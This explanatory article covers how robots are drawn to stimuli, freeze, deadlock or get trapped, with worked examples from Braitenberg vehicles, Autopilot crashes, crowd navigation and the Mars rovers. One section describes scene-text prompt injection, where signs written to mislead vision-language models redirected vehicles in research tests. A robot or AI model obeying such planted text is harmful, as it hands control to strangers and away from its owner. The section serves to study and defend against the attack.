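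The condition does not depend on the constant k, so making the motors respond more strongly would not correct the miss. The vehicle would follow the same path, only faster. The calculation assumes that the vehicle is small compared with its distance from the lamp, so it becomes unreliable in the last few centimetres.

Rañó's *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources* (2012) also shows that the vehicle's shape and control rule jointly affect its behaviour, and it finds complex, unexpected paths for the crossed vehicle even around a single source. *The bio-inspired chaotic robot* supports the comparison with a comet by proving that this vehicle moves like a mass in a potential well, a region where forces keep pulling an object back, as a bowl does with a marble. The vehicle's path can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to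 a completely different route.

The crossed vehicle speeds up as it gets closer, so it has no reason to stop at the lamp. To make it settle, a designer can have the light slow the wheels down. Suppose each sensor now acts on the wheel on its own side:

wheel speed = 1 − 0.1 × reading

With readings of 4 and 6, the wheels again run at 0.6 and 0.4 metres per second, and the vehicle turns right as before. This time it slows down as it approaches the light and stops where both readings reach 10. A lamp that gives a reading of 10 at 1 metre stops the vehicle there, and a replacement four times as bright stops it at 2 metres. Under a weak ceiling lamp whose reading peaks at 8, the vehicle still moves at 0.2 metres per second at the brightest point and drives past.

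Rañó's more general analysis leads to the same conclusion, that a vehicle of this kind can come to rest only if its wheel speed falls to zero at some light level. Even then it may keep moving. *Results on the Convergence of Braitenberg Vehicle 3a* reports that the vehicle is stable only under certain conditions and can also oscillate or repeat the same path indefinitely. A robot that circles a lamp may therefore have the same program as one that stops in front of it.

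| Wiring | Effect of light on the wheels | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Speeds them up | Turns towards the source and hits it or swings past |
| Uncrossed | Speeds them up | Turns away, unless the source is directly ahead |
| Uncrossed | Slows them down | Turns towards the source and may settle near it |
| Crossed | Slows them down | Turns away, slowly at first, and leaves |
| Uncrossed or crossed | Speeds them up to a limit, then slows them down | Can approach, turn away and return repeatedly |

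Braitenberg named the first four behaviours aggression, fear, love and exploration, in that order. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote his reminder that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". Like Brooks, he was warning about how observers describe what they see.

The two kinds of steering also differ when there are two equal lamps. A two-sensor vehicle that starts exactly midway gets equal readings and drives straight between them. Walter's sweeping photocell always reached one lamp before the other, so there was no tie, and his notes describe the tortoise visiting first one lamp and then the other. He accepted that two photocells would make a better guided missile, but preferred the robot that explored. Forces from a goal and from obstacles can similarly cancel and stop a robot short of its goal.

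### When the wrong thing gives the right reading

None of these rules identifies the source of the stimulus. Rañó's *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives* lists robots that other teams built on these rules, including a robotic rat that turns towards sounds and a robotic electric fish that measures currents in the water on each side of its body. The fish approaches objects that conduct electricity and avoids those that do not. If it were used to find one particular metal object, any other piece of metal would attract it too.

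In an early case documented in Walter's archive, a candle he had mounted on his robot Elsie only to record its path changed that path. Elsie's goal was a second candle behind a polished fire-screen. On the way, its photocell picked up the reflection of its own candle in the screen, and it chased the reflection for some time before reaching the goal. This can happen because brightness falls with the square of distance. If the light from Elsie's candle travels half a metre in total to the screen and back, the reflection can be up to 36 times as bright as an identical candle 3 metres away.

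Modern charging docks reduce this risk by sending a coded signal. iRobot's published interface for the Create 2, a programmable relative of its Roomba vacuum cleaners, lists fixed codes for the dock's two infrared beams and for a third signal close to the dock. The robot lines itself up using the two beams. Sunlight contains plenty of infrared but not the code, so it may drown out the signal but should not imitate it. A code gives less protection against reflections, because a mirror returns the correct code from the wrong direction. The code also does not distinguish between two docks of the same model.

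Lane-keeping systems in cars have a similar weakness, because they steer towards a path that software works out from painted lines. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling along a motorway in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The road split ahead, with a paved triangle between the lanes and a concrete barrier at its far end. The car steered left into the triangle, sped up and hit the barrier's crash cushion at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that the steering system had moved the car there because of limits in how its vision software tracked the lane. It also found that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

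This crash fits the definition of attraction better than most because the car steered itself out of a lane that would have taken it safely past the barrier. The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before, which suggests that the cause was the road layout rather than a random error.

Robots that follow people can switch to the wrong person. In each new image, the software has to find the person it was following, usually by position and appearance. When two people in similar coats cross paths, both may match about equally well. Chen, Sahdev and Tsotsos, who built a person-following robot at York University in Toronto, listed people in the same clothes among the difficult situations it had to handle.

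In October 2020, an automatic camera at a football match in Scotland was supposed to follow the ball but kept turning to the bald head of an assistant referee. The camera was on a fixed mount rather than a mobile robot, and Inverness Caledonian Thistle was using it to broadcast its home games. The head was round, pale and close to the play. Each turn kept the head in view, which made it easier for the software to find it again in the next image.

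### Are cars drawn to emergency lights?

Several Teslas using Autopilot have hit parked police cars and fire engines, and some commentators have compared them to moths flying into a lamp. If the comparison is right, a car should steer towards a vehicle with flashing lights beside the road, and do so less when the lights are off. If the software instead fails to detect the vehicle or brake for it, the car should stay on course and hit only what is already in its way.

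The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after identifying eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at scenes with emergency workers. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, and the scenes had flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. This pattern is consistent with the moth theory, but it would also appear if Autopilot handled every stationary vehicle badly. Emergency vehicles are among the few vehicles that regularly stand still in or beside a fast lane at night, and they nearly always have their lights on when they do.

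NHTSA widened the investigation in June 2022. In the crashes for which it had video, the scene had been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before the crash, which is 250 metres of travel at 70 miles per hour. In the 16 crashes then under review, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, on average.

The investigation ended in April 2024, after NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes of many kinds. The agency blamed Autopilot for checking drivers' attention too weakly given how much the system appeared to do. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers had misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added more warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

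None of this is evidence that the lights attracted the cars, but it does not rule out a small effect. To hit a police car 3.5 metres to one side from 250 metres away, a car has to turn by only 0.8 degrees, which a witness would hardly notice. The turn would show up in the steering records, particularly if engineers compared them with runs past the same parked car with its lights off. The effect would also have to overcome the lane-keeping system, which steers the car back towards the middle of the lane.

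In *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the technology company Fujitsu, with other colleagues, tested four widely used object detectors and seven commercial driver-assistance systems with 14 patterns of emergency lighting. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software usually ignores anything below a set threshold. As the emergency lights flashed, the score for a car rose and fell, sometimes dropping below the threshold.

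A short dropout does not necessarily cause a crash. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the detector misses a parked car in five images in a row, a car approaching at 70 miles per hour travels about 5 metres in that time. Software that keeps track of the object from earlier images can bridge such a gap, but software that requires a long run of detections before braking may have to restart its count after each dropout. The team also developed a remedy that raised the average confidence score on two of the detectors by 0.20 and the lower end of the score's range by 0.33.

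These experiments make it more plausible that emergency lights contribute to crashes by causing detection failures. The researchers measured what the detectors reported, not whether a car steered towards the lights, and they did not reconstruct any of the crashes that NHTSA had investigated. On present evidence, it is wrong to describe the cars as "drawn to" the lights. That description would also lead engineers to look at the steering rule, when the evidence supports problems in detection, braking and the driver's attention. A group of driverless cars in one street can also look like attraction, although shared routing rules may be enough to explain it.

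### Text that works as an instruction

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and produce text, such as the plan "turn left and stop at the door". The owner's instructions reach the model as text, but camera images may also contain text, on signs, posters or parcels, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish the instructions from text that happens to be in view. A sign reading "All deliveries to rear entrance" could redirect a robot that was delivering to the front desk.

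Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured how strongly text in a scene can affect such systems. They tested models for driving, landing drones and tracking objects from the air, and also used a small robotic vehicle. In the driving tests, signs designed to mislead the model produced the intended action in up to about 82% of cases. Ordinary posters aren't designed to do this, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they would. The tests do show that text can change what a vehicle does even when it doesn't come from the owner or match the task.

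This can become attraction in the full sense if the text directs the robot towards the sign. To a camera with 32 pixels per degree, letters 10 centimetres high are about 18 pixels tall at a distance of 10 metres and about twice that at 5 metres. The words therefore become easier to read as the robot approaches, much as Walter's lamp became brighter. Unlike the lamp, a sign can also direct the robot somewhere else, and its influence may end once the robot can no longer see it.

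A delivery robot has to heed some signs, such as "Road closed" and "Wet concrete", so designers cannot solve the problem by making it ignore all written words. The robot has to work out who wrote a sign and for whom, which it often cannot do from the words alone.

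## Why robots stop when nothing blocks them

The rules that steer a robot towards a stimulus can also make it stop. A delivery robot may stand in front of a gap it could pass through, or stay at a junction long after the traffic has cleared, even though its motors and sensors all work. Its planner rates no available movement as safe or useful, so it gets no command to move forward, unlike a robot whose wheels spin without progress.

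### When pull and push cancel

The simplest case comes from the artificial potential field, a method that steers the robot as if the goal pulled on it and each obstacle pushed it away. Brooks's obstacle-avoiding module used a version of it. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, developed the method mainly for robot arms and considered its use on mobile robots straightforward. The method runs fast because it needs no search through a map, and Khatib's arm controller updated its commands 225 times a second.

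If D is the distance to the goal and ρ is the shortest distance to an obstacle, the forces are

- pull = k × D
- push = η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ² when ρ is less than ρ₀, and zero otherwise

The constants k and η set the strength of each force. The limit ρ₀ keeps distant obstacles from affecting the robot, and Khatib advised choosing it to suit the robot's speed and braking ability.

Suppose k is 1, η is 10 and ρ₀ is 2 metres, and the goal lies 4 metres behind a wide, thin wall. The robot drives straight at the wall. When it is 2 metres away, the pull is 6 and the push is zero. At 1 metre, the pull is 5 and the push is 10 × (1 − 1/2)/1², which is also 5, so the robot stops with a metre of open floor in front of it.

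| Distance from the wall | Pull | Push | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 towards the wall |
| 1.0 m | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.9 m | 4.9 | 7.5 | 2.6 away from the wall |

A small movement towards or away from the wall therefore produces a force that returns the robot to the same distance. Moving sideways does not free it either, because the wide wall pushes straight back at every point along it, while the goal pulls the robot towards the point directly opposite. The halt is a stable equilibrium, and the robot ends up at the same spot wherever it starts in front of the wall.

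Another way to see this is to treat each force as the downhill slope of an energy. The total energy is

U = D²/2 + 5(1/ρ − 1/2)²

near the wall. It is 13.75 at the halting point, 13.84 ten centimetres farther out and 13.87 ten centimetres closer in. At the goal it is zero, but every route there begins with a climb. Such a spot is a local minimum, a place that looks better to the planner than every place next to it, though it is not the goal.

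The robot's step length determines whether it comes to rest there. If it moves 5 centimetres per unit of force in each cycle, it settles almost at once. At 10 centimetres per unit, it overshoots every time and rocks between about 0.92 and 1.12 metres from the wall without settling.

Khatib warned that local minima in a cluttered space could hold a robot in a stable position short of its goal. He expected local escape techniques to have limited success, because the method uses only local information about the surroundings. He wanted a slower, higher-level planner to supply a series of intermediate goals.

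### Doorways and corridors

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested potential field navigation on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. They switched off its sonar and wrote the obstacles directly into its map, so sensor noise could not explain its behaviour. They found four problems: traps such as dead ends, failure to pass between closely spaced obstacles, oscillation beside an obstacle, and oscillation in narrow passages.

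Two obstacles, such as doorposts, can stop a robot from passing through a gap that is wide enough for it. Each doorpost pushes the robot partly sideways and partly backwards. On the centre line the sideways parts cancel, but the backward parts add up. With the same constants as before, take a doorway 1 metre wide and a goal 4 metres beyond it. At 1 metre from the opening, the posts would push the robot back with a combined force of 5.6 against a pull of 5, so it halts slightly farther out, at about 1.04 metres. To get it through, the designer would have to make the pull about nine times stronger, but the robot would then come within 0.56 metres of a solid wall before halting.

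In the corridor tests, one wall jutted inwards 4 metres along the passage. CARMEL adjusted smoothly in a wide corridor. In a narrow one it began to swing from side to side and eventually collided with the wall in its map. For a push that weakens with the square of the distance, their condition for stable travel is

L³ > 4fW²V(T + τ)

where L is the distance from the centre line to each wall, W the robot's width, V its speed, T the time between updates, τ the lag of the steering motor, and f the strength of the push relative to the pull. With CARMEL's values (0.8 metres, 0.8 metres per second, 0.065 seconds, 0.3 seconds and 0.8), L has to exceed 0.84 metres. The robot is 0.8 metres wide and needs a corridor of about 1.7 metres.

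At half the speed, 1.3 metres would be enough. Koren and Borenstein therefore complained that other teams missed the problem because they worked in simulation or with slow robots. They gave up potential fields and developed the vector field histogram, which they reported did not cause the oscillations on the same hardware.

### Ways out that become loops

Designers can remove the traps mathematically if they know the shapes and positions of the obstacles in advance, though a pavement robot rarely has this information. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* proposes building the field from harmonic functions, whose value at any point equals the average over a circle around it. A point lower than all its neighbours would be below their average, so no local minimum can form in open space.

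Global planning is the more common remedy. Because it uses the whole map, it can send the robot away from the goal for a while to get around a wall. Koren and Borenstein had their fast local planner call a global planner when it detected a trap. They had tried simpler escape rules but dropped them because the resulting paths were too roundabout.

A global planner can still send a robot back and forth if the robot's map erases old obstacles. Many maps do this because most of the people and trolleys they record soon move. Suppose two doors, A and B, are 16 metres apart along a corridor. The goal is 2 metres beyond A and 14 metres beyond B, and someone has left a trolley blocking A. The robot reaches A, records the trolley and sets off for B at 0.5 metres per second. If the map erases the trolley after 20 seconds, the robot is then 10 metres from A and 6 metres from B. The planner now calculates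 a route of 12 metres through A and 20 metres through B, so the robot turns back, finds the trolley again and repeats the trip.

The robot escapes only if it keeps the trolley on its map for more than 28 seconds, by which time B is the shorter choice. But a longer memory also makes the robot avoid doors that have since become free.

A robot can follow a wall without a map by keeping the obstacle on one side and moving along it until it can head for the goal again. If it leaves the wall as soon as the direction of the goal looks clear, a hooked wall can send it back into the same dead end, and if the goal is inside a closed room, it will circle the outside forever. Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov showed in 1987 that a little memory prevents both problems. In one of their methods, the robot records where it first met the obstacle and leaves only at a point on the original straight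 line that is closer to the goal. If it returns to where it met the obstacle without finding such a point, no route exists.

The proof assumes that the robot's position estimate is accurate. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, it will be off by 0.8 metres after a 40-metre lap. A robot that recognises its starting point only within half a metre may then miss it and begin another lap.

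Recovery behaviours are set movements that a robot makes when its software detects a lack of progress. In the older navigation package of ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, the standard sequence clears part of the map, turns the robot on the spot to scan its surroundings, clears more of the map, turns the robot again and then gives up. This works well when the map still shows an obstacle that has gone, but it works badly at a pane of glass that the sensors detect only from certain angles, because clearing the map removes the only record of the glass and the robot drives at it again.

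Giving up after a few failed attempts should end the cycle. But if the software resets its count of failures whenever the robot has moved half a metre, a recovery movement that reverses 60 centimetres resets the count each time, and the robot may never reach the limit.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot moving among people has to forecast where they will be. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" that can result. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements.

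Growing uncertainty is one way to get there. Suppose a row of people walks towards a robot, with 3 metres between the centres of neighbours. The planner gives each person a radius of 0.3 metres, plus a safety margin that grows by half a metre for every second it looks ahead. After t seconds the forecast gap is

3 − 2(0.3 + 0.5t) = 2.4 − t

metres. A robot half a metre wide fits only if it meets the row within 1.9 seconds. If they will meet in 4 seconds, the forecast contains no gap at all, although the real one will be 2.4 metres wide. The forecast gap reopens as the row gets closer, but in a steady crowd there is another row behind it.

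Several teams tried to cure freezing with better forecasts, but Trautman and Krause write in the paper's abstract that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" the problem. If people walk 0.8 metres apart, with gaps of 0.2 metres between them, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot there shows no way through. People do get through such crowds, because others shift a little to let them pass. The forecast leaves out how the crowd would react to the robot. Uncertainty can still freeze a robot in a moderately busy hall, but removing it would not be enough when the hall is packed.

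Their remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. The software starts with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot, and then weighs whole combinations of paths. For every pair and every time step, it multiplies the combination's probability by

1 − αe^(−d/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, its strength. With α at 0.99 and h at 0.5, two people 20 centimetres apart reduce the combination's weight to 34% in a single step, while two people 2 metres apart leave it at 98%. Over ten steps the figures are 0.002% and 83%. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. In that combination some of the people also step aside, so paths exist that separate forecasts would have ruled out.

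### What happened in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among diners. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and the planner received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator walking nearby stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

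| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe at matched crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction for each person | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The matched figures in the last column correct the published ones for differences in crowd density. The planner with separate predictions happened to face denser crowds, with 58 of its 126 runs in the four densest groups that the team plotted, against 21 of 108 for the best joint planner. The matched figures apply each planner's unsafe rate in each density group to the same mix of crowds. On this basis, the best joint planner halves the risk, whereas the raw figures suggest that it cuts the risk to less than a third. The matched figures are still rough because some groups contain only two or three runs, but the order of the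 planners stays the same.

The unsafe runs also include behaviour other than standing still. With separate predictions, the robot often found no safe path through the crowd and crept along the edges of the test area, where it could not steer precisely enough. Trautman and colleagues count this as a form of the freezing problem, which fits the "needless evasive movements" in the original description.

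The clearest standstill came from a fourth planner, which could only drive straight at the goal and choose its speed. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. Because it could not steer around anyone, its results are weak evidence of how often a more capable planner would stop. People who drove the robot by remote control did better than every planner at every density, so there were ways through crowds where the software failed.

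### Do people make room?

Joint prediction relies on people to cooperate, but in crowds, diners hardly noticed the Caltech team's original robot, which was low and had a laptop on top. People responded well after the team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

Later evidence on cooperation is less encouraging. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in pairs, in a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove between the tables they were using. Half took part in Michigan with a 24.5-kilogram robot and half in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram one. Each pair worked alongside a robot running five versions of its software, which ranged from ignoring people to planning the movements of people and robot together.

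The cooperative versions were not clearly more accurate than the simple ones. In Michigan, a forecast that people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction was wrong by 1.15 metres on average, compared with 1.51 metres for the planner that relied most on cooperation. In Toulouse, the two errors were almost equal.

The team also scored how much the robot and the people each did to avoid a collision. Zero meant no contribution, and a negative score meant making the collision more direct. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. People in Michigan often reached around the smaller robot to place their blocks, and it became stuck near the tables and blocked them. The team suspects that the robot's size mattered but could not separate its effect from other differences between the sites.

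The version that ignored people visited the most tables. It did not detect people, so it never froze because of them, and they had to move out of its way. Participants found it less comfortable than the best learned version. Knowing that a planner avoids freezing is therefore of little use without also measuring the burden it puts on people nearby.

The Michigan result shows that a planner should estimate cooperation from what the people in front of the robot are doing, because a robot that assumes they will do an equal share of the avoiding can get stuck. The experiment involved only two people busy with blocks, so it does not show that diners in a packed cafeteria would refuse to step aside. Nor does the cafeteria experiment show how people busy with a task would respond.

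Freezing remains a problem in recent work. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that its robot at first acted too conservatively around several people, even though its forecasts updated faster than its planner. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that aligns its path with the flow of a crowd. It reports no collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a busy science museum, often among about ten people. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The robot also drove only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

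### Robots that wait for each other

Two robots can deadlock, each waiting for the other to move, with no people present. This can happen when both follow the sensible rule "if something blocks the path, wait until it moves" and meet head-on in a passage too narrow for both. 360.ru's *Роботы-доставщики заблокировали друг другу путь на узкой дорожке* (Delivery robots blocked each other's way on a narrow path) describes two wheeled robots that stopped face to face, though it offers deadlock only as a possible explanation.

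More than two robots can end up waiting for each other. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each gives way to the car on its right, they all wait indefinitely. Each car follows its rule correctly, so testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem.

Two robots blocking each other can stay stuck even if both follow the rule "reverse if you have waited ten seconds", because they may reverse together, return together and meet again. To get past each other, they have to behave differently. A priority rule can ensure this, for example by making the robot with the lower serial number reverse. However, both robots need the same rule and a way to exchange numbers, and robots from different companies may have neither. The robots can also choose at random. If each independently reverses or waits with equal probability, exactly one reverses in half of all attempts, and only one pair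 in 32 is still stuck after five attempts. Both methods assume that the reversing robot has room behind it, which a queue of pedestrians may block.

### A stopped car that learned to stay stopped

Learned control can keep a robot stationary even though nobody programmed it to stop. In imitation learning, a network learns to drive by copying recorded human drivers. When a car in the recordings is stationary, it is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the network can learn to link low speed with no acceleration, whatever the traffic light shows. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 paper by Felipe Codevilla and colleagues, calls this the inertia problem.

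Suppose a recording has ten images per second and a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. Of the 300 images, perhaps one shows the driver pressing the accelerator. A network that outputs "stay stopped" whenever the speed is zero matches the driver in the other 299, or 99.7%. The driver watches the light and moves when it changes, but a car controlled by this network would stay stopped, because the network's output now determines its next input. At zero speed it doesn't accelerate, so the speed remains zero.

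As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues, working in the CARLA driving simulator, also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to use visual signs of movement instead of relying on the speed reading alone. TransFuser, a later system trained by imitation, has a timer that makes the car creep forward if it has stood still for longer than a red light should last. The timer gets the car moving again but doesn't remove the false link between low speed and staying stopped, and the car still needs a separate check that nobody is standing in front of it.

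A network that fails to restart could still get a high average score on recorded images, because staying still scores well on nearly all of them. To detect the problem, engineers have to let the network drive and count how often it fails to restart.

### Stopping as the safe default

Designers often program robots to stop whenever they are uncertain. This is sensible because a stationary robot cannot run anyone over, and stopping gives a remote operator time to look. DoorDash's Dot, for example, weighs 350 pounds (about 159 kilograms), according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). It carries about 6,300 joules of kinetic energy at 20 miles per hour, about 400 at 5 miles per hour, and none at rest.

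The default also follows from a simple comparison. If p is the chance that moving on will cause a collision, the robot should stop when

p × cost of a collision > cost of stopping

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary one-minute stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, so it will stop for many harmless shadows and plastic bags. But the harm from stopping depends on how long the stop lasts and where it happens. If the stop lasts an hour and the harm grows in proportion, the threshold rises to about 1 in 170. A rule that always stops the robot doesn't account for location, though even a minute may be too long on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. The harm multiplies when a whole fleet stops at once.

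The Arizona robot is an example of this. DoorDash said that "Dot stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene" (quoted in Geo News, 2026). This may accurately describe the robot's last action, but it leaves out the approach. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, a report in the police trade press, says that the robot continued towards the perimeter after officers told it to turn around. Once it was inside, stopping kept it in an area that everyone else had orders to leave.

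Officers had to work around the robot until the technician collected it. Prada reports that it did not directly interfere with the operation, so the harm was small, but the stop was safe mainly in the sense that the robot hit nobody. Turning back at the perimeter would have been safer for everyone, but the robot would have had to recognise the cordon or understand an officer's command. DoorDash's product page, *Meet Dot*, lists road closures and emergency vehicles among the situations included in tests on public roads, but driving safely past a parked fire engine does not test either ability.

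*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) lists abrupt halts among the known problems of public trials, because they startle passers-by into evasive movements. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people cannot tell whether a motionless robot has switched off or is waiting for them. Their robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which made its state clearer. The turning also led to what they called the "robot dance", when a diner kept stepping round to stay in front of the robot.

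In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco began using this default to immobilise driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise, shortly before state regulators were due to vote on expanding the companies' services. The group, Safe Street Rebel, placed traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, and each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The protesters did not need to understand the software, and the cones did not damage the cars.

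Making the cars ignore objects on the bonnet would have defeated the protest, but it would also have removed a protection, because after a collision the object may be a person.

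## Ground and water that trap robots

Unlike freezing, immobilisation stops a robot whose planner has found a clear path and whose motors are running. In many cases the sensors measured the surface correctly, but the software wrongly treated it as safe.

### What shape does not reveal

Cameras and lidar can measure the height and slope of the ground well. Whether the ground will carry a wheel depends on what lies under the surface. A wheel sinks until the soil pushes back as hard as the wheel presses down. In the simplest version of a formula that vehicle engineers use for soft soil, the depth is

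z = p/k

where p is the pressure under the wheel and k is the stiffness of the soil. Take a small rover whose wheels each press down with 110 newtons on a patch 16 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres long, which is a pressure of about 7 kilopascals. On firm soil with a stiffness of 700 kilopascals per metre, the wheel sinks 1 centimetre. On loose sand with a stiffness of 140, it sinks 5 centimetres. Both patches may be flat and the same colour, so an image gives the planner no reason to prefer one.

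Grip is just as hard to see. A wheel drives forward by pushing soil backwards, and dry sand can resist that push only up to a limit. This limit is roughly the load on the wheel multiplied by the tangent of the sand's friction angle, or about 64 newtons for this wheel, assuming an angle of 30 degrees.

### Wheel slip

Wheel slip measures how much of a wheel's turning fails to become forward movement:

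s = 1 − v/(rω)

Here v is the robot's true speed, r is the wheel's radius and ω is its turning rate in radians per second. A slip of 0 means the wheel rolls without slipping, and a slip of 1 means it spins without moving the robot forward. If a wheel with a radius of 0.13 metres turns at 0.3 radians per second, its rim moves at 0.039 metres per second. If the robot advances at only 0.002 metres per second, the slip is 1 − 0.002/0.039, or about 95%.

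A robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns cannot detect this slip. In one minute it would record 2.3 metres of progress while moving 12 centimetres. To calculate slip, it must measure v without using its wheels, for example by tracking how far nearby rocks shift between two camera images.

Continued driving makes the trap deeper. A slipping wheel throws soil out from under itself and drops into the hole. To move forward, it then has to press down or push aside the soil in front of it, which takes a force of roughly

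R = bkz²/2

where b is the wheel's width. On the loose sand above, the resistance is 28 newtons at a depth of 5 centimetres. At 7.5 centimetres it is 63 newtons, which is nearly all the grip the sand can supply. The wheel therefore needs to dig only 2.5 centimetres before it stops making progress. The figures are rough, since they assume uniform sand and level ground, but they show why a control rule that keeps the wheels turning until the planned distance is complete can bury the robot.

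### Opportunity in a ripple

On 26 April 2005, NASA's Mars rover Opportunity had covered nearly 40 metres of a planned 90-metre drive when it dug itself into a ripple of windblown sand and dust about a third of a metre high and 2.5 metres wide. The wheels sank more than 10 centimetres, according to NASA JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), which uses the team's name for the ripple.

NASA JPL noted after the escape that the rover had easily crossed dozens of similar ripples. The team had good evidence that it could cross this one too, but that evidence was based on how the ripples looked, not how firm they were.

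Engineers rehearsed the escape on Earth before they moved the rover. *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005) reports that in an early attempt the wheels made about two and a half turns, while the rover moved 2.8 centimetres forward and 4.6 millimetres down. The wheels were 13 centimetres in radius, so the slip was nearly 99%. At that rate, the rover would have sunk another 16 centimetres, more than the radius of a wheel, while moving one metre forward.

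The rover did not keep sinking at that rate. Between 13 May and 4 June, the team drove in small steps and checked each one, which let them stop if the wheels were only digging. The wheels turned through 192 metres before the rover gained enough traction to move one metre and get free, an average slip of about 99.5%. Very high slip therefore does not prove that a robot is lost.

Opportunity's drivers then had the rover routinely stop about every five metres to measure its slip, which one driver called slower but safer, according to a status report on SpaceRef. If a wheel lost its grip just after a check, it could spin through the equivalent of at most five metres of travel, or about six turns, before the next check. When the rover dug in during the April drive, it still had some 50 metres of commanded travel left.

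That October, the slip check worked as intended, stopping Opportunity 5 metres into a planned 45-metre drive because measured slip had exceeded the set limit. The rover's front wheels had sunk 4 to 5 centimetres, and the team decided to back it up onto bare rock. A slip check like this is a simple runtime monitor, which tracks a robot's behaviour during operation and intervenes when a stated limit is exceeded.

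The slip check did not prevent every trap. NASA JPL's *Opportunity Rolls Free Again (Left Front Wheel)* (2006) records that Opportunity's wheels became partly embedded in another ripple at the end of a drive on 28 May 2006. *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports that the rover had made very little progress after almost 24 metres of wheel spin. It was out by 9 June, much sooner than the first time. A slip check responds only after slip has begun, so it limits how deep the wheels dig but cannot keep the rover off the sand.

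### Spirit and the hidden sand

Spirit met a worse surface in April 2009, when it had only five working wheels because one had failed in 2006. According to NASA, the rover was driving backwards beside a low plateau called Home Plate when its wheels broke through a crust and churned into the soft sand underneath, at a place the team named Troy. According to NASA's caption to an image taken before the rover got there, a darker layer covered the soft soil, so the spot looked unremarkable from a distance.

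Crusted ground can seem firm at first contact because the crust may hold for a moment, or hold a lightly loaded wheel, before giving way. By the time slip rises, the wheel is already in the soil below. Spirit's wheels dug themselves more than hub deep, according to *Mars Rover Yielding New Clues While Lodged in Martian Soil* (2009).

The team again rehearsed on Earth. NASA JPL's *Test Rover Sinks into Prepared Soil* (2009) shows engineers driving a test rover off a sheet of plywood into soft soil to get it stuck. They also planned to put a rock beneath it to match Spirit's situation more closely. This time the team could not free the rover. A second wheel failed during the attempts, and on 26 January 2010 NASA declared Spirit a "stationary research platform", as Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reports.

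Differences in the rovers' working wheels complicate the comparison of ripple and crust. Opportunity had six driven wheels, while Spirit had five at first and then four, so Spirit had less thrust and had to drag its dead wheels through the sand. With all six working, it might have got out of Troy, though the crust still explains why nobody steered it around the place.

### Estimating where a robot can go

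Traversability is an estimate of whether a robot can cross a patch of ground, and at what cost. Software often starts from a grid of heights built from lidar or stereo cameras. For each cell it calculates the slope and the largest step up or down to a neighbouring cell, and compares them with what the robot can manage:

cost = the larger of slope/slope limit and step/step limit

A cell with a cost above 1 counts as impassable, and the planner looks for a route through cells with low costs. For a wheeled robot that can climb 20 degrees and a step of 20 centimetres, the rule gives these results:

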